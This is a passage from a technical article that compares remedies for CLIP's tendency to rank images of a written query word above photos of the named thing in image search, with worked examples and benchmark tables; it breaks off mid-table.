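The developers guessed that one direction in the shared space tracks how much text a picture contains and little else. To find it, they collected pictures with and without text and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from their embeddings. Such a classifier multiplies each of the 512 numbers in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The weights for the answer "contains text" form a vector, b, which the developers called the textness bias. (They also tried a second method, which led to a similar vector.) They then replaced the query embedding q with

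q + s · b

where the scale s sets how strongly the search favors text, or avoids it if s is negative.

For each search term, PicCollage tried scales of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and showed the top ten results for each scale in a row. In the grids for "beach" and "halloween", the preference for text grew from the −2 row to the 2 row. PicCollage judged these results by eye and reports no count of word images and no measure of whether the right photos moved up. The trial is decent evidence that b changes the ranking in the intended direction, but it provides little evidence about how well the results suit users.

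The scales don't carry over to other systems, because the effect of a scale of −2 depends on the lengths of the vectors b and q.

### Why a negative scale penalizes text

Let x be a picture embedding of length one. Its score for the changed query is

(q + s · b) · x = q · x + s(b · x)

The first term is the ordinary score. The second depends on b · x, which is larger for pictures the classifier scores as more textual, so a negative s penalizes pictures for looking textual. Scaling the changed query back to length one divides every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. The provider can therefore keep its existing index and change only the query vector.

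In this illustrative example, b has length one and s is −0.2. The card and the two plain photos have the same ordinary scores as in the earlier three-picture gallery.

| Picture | Score for "cat" | b · x | Score with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card reading "cat" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Photo of a cat | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Photo of a cat with a watermark | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

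The penalty puts the plain photo of the cat first, as would any scale below −0.15. But the watermarked photo, which previously tied with the plain one, now ranks below the card, and only a scale below −0.3 would put it above the card.

This happens because b · x doesn't depend on the query. The shortcut comes from a match between the query and particular words in a picture, whereas the penalty applies to anything that looks like writing. Torralba and colleagues found that CLIP's spelling information lies in directions that carry almost no information about objects, which makes PicCollage's guess plausible. But they needed 64 numbers to represent the spelling, and the single number b · x can't identify a word.

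A search for a brand or a sign can go wrong for the same reason, for example when a shopper types "Lumo", an invented brand of hand soap, and the system applies the same scale of −0.2.

| Picture | Score for "Lumo" | b · x | Score with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soap bottle labeled "Lumo" | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Soap bottle without a label | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Glass lamp | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

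The right answer falls from first place to third. In a real catalog it could fall much further, because every product without lettering whose ordinary score is above 0.24 would rank above it. With 200 such products, the bottle would drop to 201st place.

The provider could set s to zero for such queries, or make it positive. PicCollage presents the scale as a way to control the amount of text in the results, so the same vector could serve both kinds of search. Someone still has to decide whether a query is meant to find text, which isn't obvious for "apple". A positive scale is also imprecise for text search, because it raises the scores of all labeled bottles along with the one labeled "Lumo".

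### Adding the vector to the pictures instead

PicCollage also tried adding b to the picture embeddings, and found that adding it to the query was "much more effective". The formula for cosine similarity explains why. With q and x at length one, the score of a changed picture is

(q · x + s(b · q)) / ‖x + s · b‖

The added term in the numerator, s(b · q), is the same for every picture. It contains no information about which pictures have text in them. The order can change only through the denominator, the length of the changed picture vector:

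‖x + s · b‖ = √(1 + 2s(b · x) + s²‖b‖²)

When s is negative, this length is smaller for a picture with a large b · x. Dividing a positive number by a smaller length gives a higher score, so the change favors textual pictures, the opposite of what the developers wanted. If b · q is zero and s is −0.2, the card's score in the cat example rises from 0.30 to about 0.309, and the plain photo's score falls from 0.27 to about 0.267. Other values of b · q hardly change this effect. It would reverse only if the scale were large enough to make the numerators negative.

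The effect is also weak. For small s, ignoring terms that are nearly the same for every picture, the score changes by about −s(b · x)(q · x), while changing the query contributes s(b · x). Since q · x is around 0.3 for a good match, the picture-side effect is less than a third as large and has the wrong sign.

This fits PicCollage's observation that changing the query worked better, but PicCollage doesn't mention results moving the wrong way. Part of the difference may come from the published code, which adds b before scaling the picture embeddings to length one, so b has less influence on pictures whose original embeddings are longer. That could hide a small effect in a grid of ten results.

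### How reliable one direction can be

The usual benchmarks for typographic attacks can't measure the effect of PicCollage's correction. A classifier compares several labels for one picture, and adding s · b to every label vector changes every score by the same amount, s(b · x). The difference between the scores for "clock" and "taxi" therefore stays the same, apart from small effects of rescaling the label vectors. A model with the correction would get nearly the same result on SCAM's sticky notes as one without it, even if its search results had greatly improved.

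The training pictures for b are another source of uncertainty. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ordinary ImageNet pictures from pictures on which they had printed a word. It separated the two groups perfectly, but it put many ordinary pictures with real text in the group without text because it had learned the look of the researchers' own lettering. PicCollage's vector could have a similar problem, depending on what its lettered pictures had in common. If most were posters and greeting cards, b might penalize flat graphic design and miss a handwritten label.

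The closest measured counterpart deals with look-alikes rather than written words. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, collected about 1,200 pictures of 16 kinds of thing, some real and some toys, statues, drawings or chance resemblances. For each kind, they subtracted the average CLIP ViT-B/32 embedding of pictures of the real thing from that of the look-alikes. To correct a query such as "cat", they averaged these differences over the other 15 kinds and subtracted a multiple of that average from the query's embedding.

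They then searched CC12M, and paid workers judged whether the top five results showed the real thing.

| Query | Real, unchanged query | Real, changed query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {object} | 23.1% | 77.7% |
| an image of {object} | 23.7% | 82.6% |
| A photo of a {object} | 54.0% | 86.0% |
| a photo of a real {object} | 66.3% | 83.3% |

These are large gains for one vector addition, and they carried over to categories that weren't used to compute the direction. They make it much more plausible that a textness direction could work too. Adding the direction to find look-alikes on purpose helped less, raising accuracy from 46.3% to 52.5% for "An artificial {object}".

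In a related experiment, Cohen and colleagues moved picture embeddings along the same direction in small steps. Small shifts turned look-alikes into real examples, but very large ones sometimes led to a different kind of thing. A provider choosing s for a textness vector would face the same limit, because a scale large enough to remove every word image might also pull the search away from cats.

### Prompt templates

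A prompt template adds a fixed phrase around the query, so "cat" becomes "a photo of a cat". PicCollage knew of a prompt-based fix by Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, but doubted it would suit a search engine because users type whatever they like.

The search provider can add the phrase to a query automatically, so users don't have to type it themselves. *Query Prompt Engineering*, a documentation page from the vector search software company Marqo, recommends this. Its suggestions include "An image of <QUERY>" and "An Amazon product image of <QUERY>", which make a short query look more like the captions CLIP learned from.

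A template might help against word images in particular, because captions that begin "a photo of a cat" probably accompany photographs of cats more often than cards with the word on them. The look-alike results suggest that the template's wording matters a lot. "A photo of a" more than doubled the share of real objects compared with the bare name, while "an image of", Marqo's generic template, made almost no difference, perhaps because a drawing is an image but not a photo. "A photo of a" would protect less against the shortcut, since a photograph of a sign reading "cat" is also a photo.

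Marqo's documentation doesn't include a test of templates on word images. The available evidence comes from classification and shows that a template isn't enough. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) tested CLIP on real photographs of objects with misleading words attached, using labels of the form "a photo of a ...". Its accuracy averaged only 46.82% over three collections. They didn't test the object names alone, so the template may have helped somewhat.

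More specific wording can work better when the printed word is known. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed a random wrong class name on each of 500 ImageNet pictures. CLIP first chose between "an image of" the pictured object and "an image of" the thing the word named. The researchers then added a longer version of each option that included "with a word ... written on top of it", with the printed word filled in. Accuracy improved by 30% for CLIP's base model and 58% for its large one.

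This is hard to do in a search engine because the longer option has to contain the word in the picture, and the pictures in a gallery have different words or none. A query such as "a photo of a cat with a word written on it" would describe pictures with writing on them, which is the opposite of what the user wants.

In ordinary retrieval, a template may make little difference. *Highlighting What Matters* (2025) tested CLIP's ViT-L/14 on queries about attributes of a scene, such as the time of day. Replacing "Find me an everyday image that ..." with "A photo that ..." raised average Recall@1 from 33.7% to 33.8%. Those queries were already full sentences, though, and added context can help a one-word query more.

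### Negative query terms

Some search software allows negative weights on query terms. Marqo's *Multi-term Queries* describes a system that embeds each term separately and takes a weighted average of the embeddings, so a negative weight moves the search away from that term. On Marqo's demonstration site, a user who searches for "shirt" can enter "business" in a "less of" box, and the system gives "shirt" a weight of 1 and "business" a weight of −1.1.

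Elliott and colleagues, who work at Marqo, write the combination as a sum of text embeddings scaled back to length one. For one negative term with embedding t and weight −w, the ranking therefore depends on

q · x − w(t · x)

This is PicCollage's formula with t in place of b and −w in place of s. A provider could use "text, lettering" as the negative term and would need no training pictures.

When "text" is the negative term in a query, its embedding measures writing in a picture less directly than a classifier trained on pictures would. The query-word shortcut also applies to this term, so CLIP would match it with pictures that display the word "text". The penalty might therefore be largest for those pictures and small for a picture of a card that reads "cat".

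A term that includes the query, such as "the word cat", would penalize matching words instead of all writing. Suppose the card scores 0.30 for "cat" and 0.34 for "the word cat", and the photo scores 0.27 and 0.22. With a weight of −0.4, the card's final score is 0.164 and the photo's is 0.182, so the photo ranks higher. However, the two phrases have a lot in common, and subtracting too much of "the word cat" would remove the animal from the query as well as the written word.

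All of this is untested. Marqo's examples concern style and picture quality, and Elliott and colleagues show sample results without measuring them. The weights vary widely even for the same purpose. The documentation gives terms such as "low resolution, blurry, jpeg artifacts" a weight of −0.2 on one page and −0.4 on another, while Elliott and colleagues give a similar phrase −1.1. Anyone applying the method to word images would have to find a suitable weight by experiment.

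### Defense-Prefix

Defense-Prefix also changes only the text side, but before the text encoder runs. CLIP's text encoder looks up a learned vector for each piece of its input and then processes the sequence. Azuma and Matsui added one vector to this vocabulary, the DP token, and placed it before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". They trained this vector and left the rest of CLIP unchanged.

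The training used pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, each with a copy that had a wrong class name printed on it. It minimized

L = L₀ + 3L₁

The defense loss, L₀, is small when CLIP ranks the pictured object above the printed word using labels that contain the token. The identity loss, L₁, is small when adding the token to the labels barely changes CLIP's label probabilities for the picture without the printed word. Without the identity loss, average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 61.55% to 55.43%, so the token had started to change what the class names meant.

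The table gives classification accuracy for ViT-B/32. Azuma and Matsui made the RTA-100 collection by photographing objects with wrong names on tags. PAINT is an earlier remedy, and its developers had published similar photographs.

| Test pictures | CLIP | With Defense-Prefix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten ordinary collections | 61.55% | 60.91% |
| The same ten with wrong names printed on them | 34.59% | 44.20% |
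| Torralba and colleagues' photographs (171) | 43.27% | 71.93% |
| PAINT's photographs (110) | 50.00% | 63.64% |
| RTA-100 (1,000) | 47.20% | 58.00% |

Azuma and Matsui report an average gain of 17.7 points on real photographs, weighting the three collections equally. Weighting every photograph equally lowers the gain to about 13 points, because the largest collection improved least. That is still a considerable gain for a single vector, and performance on ordinary pictures drops by less than one point.

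Later tests by other researchers mostly confirm that the prefix helps. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that it raised average accuracy across five OpenCLIP models from 55.1% to 63.6% on RTA-100 and barely changed accuracy on plain ImageNet pictures. Hufe and colleagues found that in one of these models, ViT-L, the prefix raised accuracy by 1.94 points on the 100 ImageNet classes used for training but lowered it by 3.42 points on types of aircraft. They suspect that the token had partly learned to classify those 100 classes. This matters for search because most queries name something outside the training classes.

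The token passes through the text encoder with the class name, so it can change "dog" and "mouse" in different ways, whereas PicCollage's b shifts every query by the same vector. Azuma and Matsui also used CLIP to guide an image generator. Without the token, pictures for prompts such as "peas" and "corn" contained the written word; with it, they contained nonsense strings but still resembled the thing. These are only a few samples, but they suggest that the token removes spelling from the text embedding and keeps most of the meaning.

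That is what a search for "cat" would need, and Azuma and Matsui point out that their method works with picture embeddings computed in advance. They also reused a token in RegionCLIP, a system that finds and names objects within a picture. On COCO pictures with misleading words printed over the objects, RegionCLIP's score for naming them rose from 25.0 to 41.0 when it was given the objects' locations, and from 11.0 to 14.4 when it had to find them itself. But they didn't test the method on search.

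A search engine would have to extend Defense-Prefix from class names to free queries. *QuISE* (2026) notes that the method depends on a list of class names, and a query like "two people outside a bakery" has no single class name to put the token in front of. The tests of token position offer a starting point. Accuracy on the real photographs was 63.11% with the token at the beginning of the whole label, nearly as good as the 64.52% with it directly before the class name. With the token at the end, accuracy fell to 55.69%. Repeating the token before every noun looks less promising, since using two or three in a row lowered accuracy, though Azuma and Matsui didn't try spreading copies through a sentence.

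The method also has to work for ranking pictures, not just for choosing a label. The defense loss compares labels for one picture and never compares a card reading "cat" with a photo of a cat. Every training picture with lettering also contained a real object, so the token was not trained on plain cards. It probably lowers a card's score, since weakening the match with spelling is the most natural way to reduce the defense loss, but nobody has measured by how much. A researcher could easily test this by adding cards to a gallery of ImageNet photographs, searching for the class names with and without the token, and comparing the ranks.

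To use the token, a provider also needs access to the text encoder's input. If a service accepts only ordinary text and returns an embedding, the provider can't insert a new vector, but could still use a template or add b to the embedding.

The token could also worsen searches for brands and signs, because they depend on the same spelling match that it weakens. The identity loss preserves how CLIP assigns class names to ordinary pictures, but nothing in the training rewards finding a picture by the words in it.

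## Changing the image encoder

Defense-Prefix and the other query corrections don't change the gallery's embeddings, which still contain information about any text the encoder detected in the pictures. Researchers have also tried to remove this information by projecting the finished embeddings, switching off parts of the encoder, or training a new encoder on pictures without text.

### The "forget to spell" projection

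Torralba and colleagues found that the directions in which CLIP encodes spelling carry almost no information about objects. If so, discarding those directions should remove written words and leave the objects mostly intact. Their "forget to spell" projection is a matrix W that turns an embedding of 512 numbers into one of 256. In a search, the system would apply it to both the query embedding t and the picture embedding v:

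s(q, x) = (Wt · Wv) / (‖Wt‖ ‖Wv‖)

Each training example had five parts: an ImageNet photo, its label as text ("an image of a ..."), a string as text, a picture of that string on a white background, and the photo with the string printed on it. Half of the strings were English words and half were random letters. CLIP itself stayed fixed, so the researchers could embed everything once and train only W. The loss was

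L = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ − S + 0.5 · ‖I − WWᵀ‖

The three P terms are contrastive losses like CLIP's. They fall when W brings the lettered photo closer to the same photo without lettering, or either photo closer to the object's label. S is the same kind of loss for a pair that has only the string in common. S has a minus sign, so training pushes such pairs apart. The researchers tried three losses for such pairs and kept one.

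The last term is the orthogonality term (I is the identity matrix). It is zero when the rows of W have length one and are at right angles to each other. W can then keep or discard directions but can't stretch them. With 512 rows, W would only rotate the space and leave every score unchanged, so the effect must come from the 256 directions that W discards.

The table shows results on the validation data, including those for a version trained with the same losses but no orthogonality term. In the last two rows, CLIP's task was to find the matching string among 20,258.

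| Given | To find | CLIP | With projection | No orthogonality term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photo | Its object label | 56.72% | 50.37% | 12.89% |
| Photo with a string printed on it | Its object label | 33.04% | 40.62% | 9.40% |
| Photo with a real word printed on it | The same photo without it | 89.97% | 97.84% | 23.48% |
| Picture of a real word | The word as text | 76.27% | 1.39% | 0.01% |
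| Picture of a nonsense string | The string as text | 61.88% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

With the projection, a printed string lowers accuracy by about 10 points instead of 24. But the projection also lowers accuracy on plain photos by more than 6 points, a large loss for a gallery where few pictures contain text. The orthogonality term is essential, since without it W ruins object recognition along with spelling.

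The projection did better on real photographs. On 180 pictures of objects with misleading notes, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%, although W was trained only on digitally printed strings.

For search, the useful property is that an orthogonal W splits the ordinary score into two parts:

t · v = (Wt) · (Wv) + (the part from the discarded directions)

Suppose the card reading "cat" gets 0.12 of its 0.30 score from the directions that W keeps, and the photo of a cat gets 0.23 of its 0.27 score from them. After the projection, the photo ranks first unless W shortens the card's embedding to about half the length of the photo's. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the split for real word images.

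The card could still partly match the query. The 1.39% success rate for real words is about 280 times the rate of random guessing and much higher than the rate for nonsense strings. The remaining match may therefore come mostly from the weak link between a written word and its meaning, which would still draw a card reading "cat" toward the query. When Torralba and colleagues used the projection to guide an image generator, letters from the prompt still appeared in some of the pictures.

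A fixed projection works on embeddings that the provider has already stored. Multiplying each one by W takes far less computation than running the encoder, and the new index needs half the space. The provider could even keep the original index, because

(Wt) · (Wv) = (WᵀWt) · v

The system would search with WᵀWt in place of t and divide each score by ‖Wv‖, which means storing one extra number per picture. A search for a sign could still use the ordinary t on the same index. Training W requires only embeddings, so a provider that rents its embedding model could train W without access to the model's weights.

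### Switching off attention heads

Dyslexify removes the written word earlier, at the attention heads that carry it into the summary token. To choose the heads, Hufe and colleagues blocked them one at a time, keeping each block that helped against misleading words. They stopped when the total drop in accuracy on plain pictures from ImageNet-100, their 100-category subset of ImageNet, reached one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row hadn't helped. In the finished model, the chosen heads add nothing to the summary token, while the patch tokens exchange information as before.

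The table gives accuracy for five OpenCLIP models on Azuma and Matsui's RTA-100 photographs and on plain pictures. The last column shows accuracy at recognizing words in cropped photographs, given a short list of candidates.

| Model | Heads switched off | RTA-100 | ImageNet-100 | Word recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 56.3% → 68.3% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
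| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 54.4% → 71.0% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 53.1% → 68.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 50.0% → 62.0% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.0% → 72.9% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Accuracy on plain pictures hardly changes, so the tradeoff is much better than the projection's. The loss can exceed the one-point limit on other subjects, however. ViT-L lost 1.17 points on food and 1.74 on types of aircraft. A provider with a specialized catalog could choose the heads using its own pictures, as Hufe and colleagues did for a model that classifies skin lesions. The method recovered up to 19.3 of the roughly 22 points lost to misleading words there.

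The three largest models still recognized more than half of the cropped words, so their embeddings contain a good deal of information about spelling. A card reading "cat" would probably score lower for the query "cat" but keep part of its advantage.

The provider has to run every picture through the modified encoder. It can't correct stored embeddings by subtracting a fixed quantity, because later layers process whatever the heads add to the summary token. At the speed measured in *The Photo Gap*, embedding 100 million pictures with ViT-L/14 would take about 12 days. The text encoder doesn't change, so queries work as before and need no extra computation.

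### Faster and more selective versions

Two papers from 2026 use Dyslexify's intervention but choose the heads differently. In July, Liu and colleagues dropped the step-by-step search. They sampled random directions in each head's output and measured how much of the contribution along each direction came from patches with lettering. They then switched off the heads that scored more than one standard deviation above their layer's average.

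This needed 1,280 unlabeled pictures with text added at the edges and took 7.5 to 45.7 seconds per model. Dyslexify's search on the full training set took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L, although Hufe and colleagues say a much smaller sample gives nearly the same heads.

Switching off more heads doesn't always help. In ViT-H/14, accuracy on RTA-100 was 66.5% with 4 heads switched off, 76.3% with 15 and 75.9% with 24.

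In November, Liu and colleagues added a version that acts only on some pictures. For each selected head, it measures the size φ of the head's contribution to the summary token and switches the head off if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on pictures without text. The researchers chose the threshold θ for each model using lettered pictures. The table compares averages over five OpenCLIP models.

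| Method | RTA-100 | Plain ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Dyslexify, as published | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Random directions (July) | 71.7% | 81.0% |
| Learned features (November) | 70.8% | 81.1% |
| Learned features, only when a head is unusually active | 69.4% | 81.2% |

The improvements over Dyslexify are modest, and the selective version gives up some protection for a very small gain on plain pictures. The selective version helps more when the original choice of heads was too aggressive. With another way of choosing heads, ViT-bigG/14 lost about 3 points on plain pictures, and the selective version reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

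The other method needs no added text. It takes the pictures that most strongly activate each of a head's features and computes how similar their embeddings are. A low average similarity suggests a text feature, because pictures that have only lettering in common don't look alike.

A shop should be careful about using this method on its own catalog, because words repeated across many photos, such as "SALE" and "FREE SHIPPING", could distort the results. When the researchers printed words from a set of only five on the scoring pictures, the rank correlation between the method's ranking of heads in ViT-B/16 and their measured effects fell from 0.611 to 0.166. The repeated words made the embeddings more alike, so text features looked like object features. Using DINOv2, which learned without text, to compare the pictures avoided this problem.

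The selective version is attractive for search because pictures without text would mostly keep their existing embeddings. A provider that already knows which pictures contain text could re-embed only those, but the gallery would then contain embeddings from slightly different encoders. Switching off heads might raise or lower a picture's scores for every query, which would change its rank in a search. The paper tests only classification, where such a shift would not change the picture's label.

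These methods are also less suited to newer embedding systems built on vision-language models, which often use all the patch tokens. Hufe and colleagues point out that written words can still influence the model through those tokens. In July, Liu and colleagues removed the selected heads' output from every token in seven vision-language models, but accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading words rose by at most 1.7 points.

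### Training on pictures without text

Training does little to teach an image encoder to read if the captions never repeat words shown in the pictures. Lin and colleagues removed every LAION-2B picture in which their OCR program found text. They then kept only the image-caption pairs with high scores for caption match and visual appeal, and removed duplicates. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on the remaining 107 million pairs.

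The table compares it with other models on their reading test, which measures the similarity between words and pictures of those words, and on DataComp's retrieval tasks.

| Training data | Pairs | Reading test | Retrieval | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B, pictures without text | 107 million | 0.163 | 0.421 | 52.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 0.317 | 0.501 | 63.3% |
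| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.368 | 0.560 | 66.6% |
| DataComp, unfiltered | 128 million | 0.268 | 0.219 | 17.6% |
| DataComp, unfiltered | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 0.419 | 45.9% |

The text-filtered model is clearly worse at retrieval than OpenAI's CLIP, but it had only about a quarter as much training data. The smaller dataset is probably the main reason, since text-free pictures gave slightly better retrieval than a random selection when Lin and colleagues held the number of pairs constant.

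The text-filtered model also matched the DataComp model trained on twelve times as many pairs. This doesn't show the effect of removing text alone, because Lin and colleagues also selected pairs for caption match and appearance.

Scores on the reading test fall in different ranges for different models, so its score of 0.163 doesn't mean it reads half as well as OpenAI's CLIP. It may still have learned to read a little, because the OCR program missed some text.

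In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple (2023) ran a better-controlled comparison. They started with 1.1 billion pairs, about 40% of which had text in the picture. They trained one ViT-B/16 model on all the pairs, one on a random 0.7 billion and one on the 0.7 billion without detected text. They trained a fourth on all 1.1 billion, with the text in the pictures blurred until people couldn't read it. All four models were trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size.

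To test the effect of misleading words, researchers printed a wrong category name on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, choosing the one CLIP was most likely to confuse with the right one.

| Training pictures | ImageNet | With wrong names printed | COCO, text to image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1.1 billion | 68.66% | 35.73% | 41.34% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.18% | 35.72% | 41.31% |
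| 0.7 billion without text | 70.77% | 68.78% | 42.54% |
| All 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.34% | 45.78% | 41.48% |

Filtering almost eliminated the effect of the printed names, and the model also got better at recognizing plain pictures and finding photographs from captions. This is the strongest result of any encoder remedy, and the comparison with a random selection of the same size shows that it didn't come from using fewer pictures. Filtering similarly protected the larger ViT-L/14, raising its accuracy on lettered pictures from 41.50% to 74.55%. Its gain on plain pictures was only 0.3 points, so large models may benefit less in other ways.

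Blurring had a much smaller effect than filtering, possibly because the text detector misses some words. Filtering discards any picture in which the detector finds text, so it often removes the missed words too, but blurring leaves them legible, and the caption may repeat them. Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Training from scratch takes by far the most computation. In one study, each model processed about 11 billion picture-caption pairs, counting repeats. Fine-tuning an existing model takes less computation. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes how PAINT trains CLIP further on pictures with misleading words, then blends the new weights with the original ones. Either way, the provider has to embed the whole gallery again. After training from scratch, the provider also has to replace the text encoder, because the old one doesn't share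 an embedding space with the new image encoder.

### Choosing between them

For a search provider, the remedies differ most in what happens to the existing index.

| Remedy | Work on the gallery | Evidence about reading | Closest test to search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Forget to spell" projection | Multiply stored embeddings by a matrix | Finding a pictured word's text: 76.27% → 1.39% | Matching photos with and without printed words |
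| Switching off heads | Embed every picture again | Recognizing cropped words: down 12 to 31 points | None |
| Training without text | Train a model, then embed every picture again | Finding TextCaps pictures: 56.34% → 31.83% | Finding COCO photographs from captions |

All three would make it harder to find a brand or a sign. The TextCaps figures, from Lin and colleagues' experiments with BLIP, come closest to measuring such searches.

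Keeping images that contain text in the training data doesn't solve this if their captions never repeat the words. A BLIP model trained only on such pairs reached 38.05% on TextCaps, still far below the result for a random selection. The captions that cause the shortcut also seem to be the ones that teach a model to find signs.

With the projection, the provider can keep the original embeddings and apply W only when a user wants pictures of the thing the query names. With the other two remedies, the provider would have to store a second set of embeddings from an unmodified encoder. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading it, which isn't true of most product catalogs.

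None of these studies used a typed query to rank a gallery containing both images of the written word and images of what it names. The COCO result shows that filtering doesn't harm ordinary photo search, but COCO's images contain too little text to show whether filtering removes the shortcut. Based on the classification results, a provider already planning to train a new model has good reason to filter text out of its training data, while one with a large existing index could try the projection first, with little effort. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their filtered model may be unable to read text in images, and recommend using a separate OCR model for that.

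## Separating text search from picture search, and cleaning catalog images

A search provider can also leave the image encoder unchanged and store the words in each picture in a separate index, so that a search for a sign doesn't depend on how well CLIP recognizes text. Or it can remove added text from pictures before the encoder embeds them. Online shops are best placed to do this because they decide which photos enter the catalog.

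### A separate index for written words

An OCR program builds a text index by reading each picture once and storing the words it finds. A text search then looks for the query among those words. Unlike CLIP, it can require an exact match, so "Gat" doesn't count as "cat".

Immich, a program for managing personal photos and videos, offers both kinds of search. Its documentation page *Searching* lists "Contextual" search, which uses CLIP to search the content of photos and videos, separately from OCR search for text in images. Someone looking for a half-remembered screenshot can choose OCR search, so the system doesn't have to infer what "apple" means. But users have to know about both options and pick the right one.

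A separate OCR index makes text search more dependable, but the query-word shortcut remains in picture search because the image encoder still responds to text in images. In a contextual search for "cat", a card with the word on it gets the same CLIP score as it would without the index and can still outrank a photo of a cat.

The choice of CLIP model may matter more for the shortcut. Immich lets the administrator choose from dozens of models and publishes their average recall on caption queries. For English, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores 69.9% and a SigLIP ViT-B/16 trained on WebLI scores 81.9%, with similar memory use. SigLIP models trained on WebLI were also harder to mislead with sticky notes in the SCAM benchmark, so switching to one would probably weaken the shortcut too. Immich has to reprocess the whole library after a switch.

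### Combining the two scores

A system with a single search box can add the two scores together:

score = s(q, x) + w · m(q, x)

Here s is the CLIP score, m is 1 if the OCR program found the query in the picture and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight that the system can change for each query. A positive w suits a search for a sign or a brand. If w is zero, the system ranks by the CLIP score alone, so the shortcut remains. A negative w penalizes pictures that display the query word. The scores in this example are illustrative.

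| Picture | CLIP score for "cat" | OCR match | w = 0.1 | w = −0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poster with a cat and the word "cat" | 0.31 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Card reading "cat" | 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Photo of a cat | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Photo of a cat with a watermark | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The negative weight puts both cat photos first. Unlike PicCollage's textness vector, the OCR match leaves the watermarked photo's score unchanged. But the penalty lowers the poster's score, even though the poster shows a cat, and it fails whenever the OCR program misreads the card.

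CLIP scores differ by only a few hundredths, so even a small weight can determine the whole ranking. At w = 0.1, a picture of a dog with "cat" written on it would outrank the plain photo of a cat. The right weight also depends on the query, as the fixed-weight results on the StacMR benchmark showed.

Adobe Express, a design app, combines text and picture search over about 300,000 templates for things like invitations and social media posts. *Smart Multi-Modal Search* (Aroraa, King and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which first matches the query with the templates' text and metadata, such as titles and topics. It then reorders the best 10,000 results, giving about two-thirds of the weight to the CLIP score and one-third to the original ranking score. In a live test, adding CLIP this way raised the click-through rate by 7% and the rate at which users exported a design by 4%. Ranking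 by CLIP alone had given too little variety for broad queries and too few recent templates.

Adobe later added a second image-text model for queries of four or more words, which was better at identifying the purpose of a design. People who judged a sample of results found that both versions handled shorter queries well, but the new one was much better on longer ones. In a live test on long queries, the click-through rate rose by 17% and the share of searches without results fell by 46%.

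Word count is a very simple query classifier, and it wouldn't separate "cat" from the invented soap brand "Lumo", since both are one word. A shop could check the query against its list of brand names instead, though "apple" could still mean the fruit or the brand.

Adobe's templates also show that an image containing the query word can be a good result. Someone who searches for "birthday card" may well want a design that says "Happy Birthday". Aroraa and colleagues' CLIP model embeds the finished design, including its text, so a template that displays the query could gain from both the keyword match and the CLIP score. They don't measure how lettering affects the ranking.

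### Using product text to look past overlays

Overlays can also distort comparisons between products, because two unrelated items with the same sale banner may have more similar picture embeddings. In *Text-Guided Visual Representation Learning for Robust Multimodal E-Commerce Recommendation*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and JD.com, call products "poster-style listings" if their photos have sale text, price tags, coupons or decorative layouts on them. They designed TGQ-Former to reduce the influence of these additions on product recommendations.

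TGQ-Former starts from one product and looks for related ones, a task called item-to-item retrieval. A Chinese version of CLIP's ViT-B/16, left unchanged, turns the product photo into patch tokens. A smaller network called a connector condenses the tokens into a few vectors. A language model takes these vectors, along with the product's brand, category and title, and produces a single embedding.

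The connector uses internal vectors to collect information from the patches. The paper calls these vectors queries, but they are unrelated to what shoppers type. Some come from the product's text. For a listing titled "leather handbag", these should give more weight to patches showing the bag than to a banner above it. Three other queries start with random values and are trained to pick up visual details that the text leaves out.

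A gate then adjusts each vector e that the connector produces:

e′ = 2σ(g) ⊙ e

The gate's values g come from a small network, σ turns each value into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each entry of e can therefore shrink almost to zero or nearly double. The vectors from the text-based queries and those from the free queries have separate gates. The gate for the text-based vectors uses CLIP's similarity between the photo and the title, so it can learn to give those vectors less weight when the photo and title match poorly. The gate for the free vectors uses only the picture. An additional training loss discourages the two groups of vectors from repeating the same information.

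Guo and colleagues trained the system on 3.5 million product pairs derived from a year of add-to-cart records. The system then ranked about 134,000 items for each test product. Hit Rate@100 is the share of test products for which at least one related item appeared in the first 100 results. The table compares TGQ-Former with NoteLLM-2, the strongest earlier connector on this measure.

| Language model | NoteLLM-2 | TGQ-Former | Gain in points |
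| --- | --- | --- | --- |
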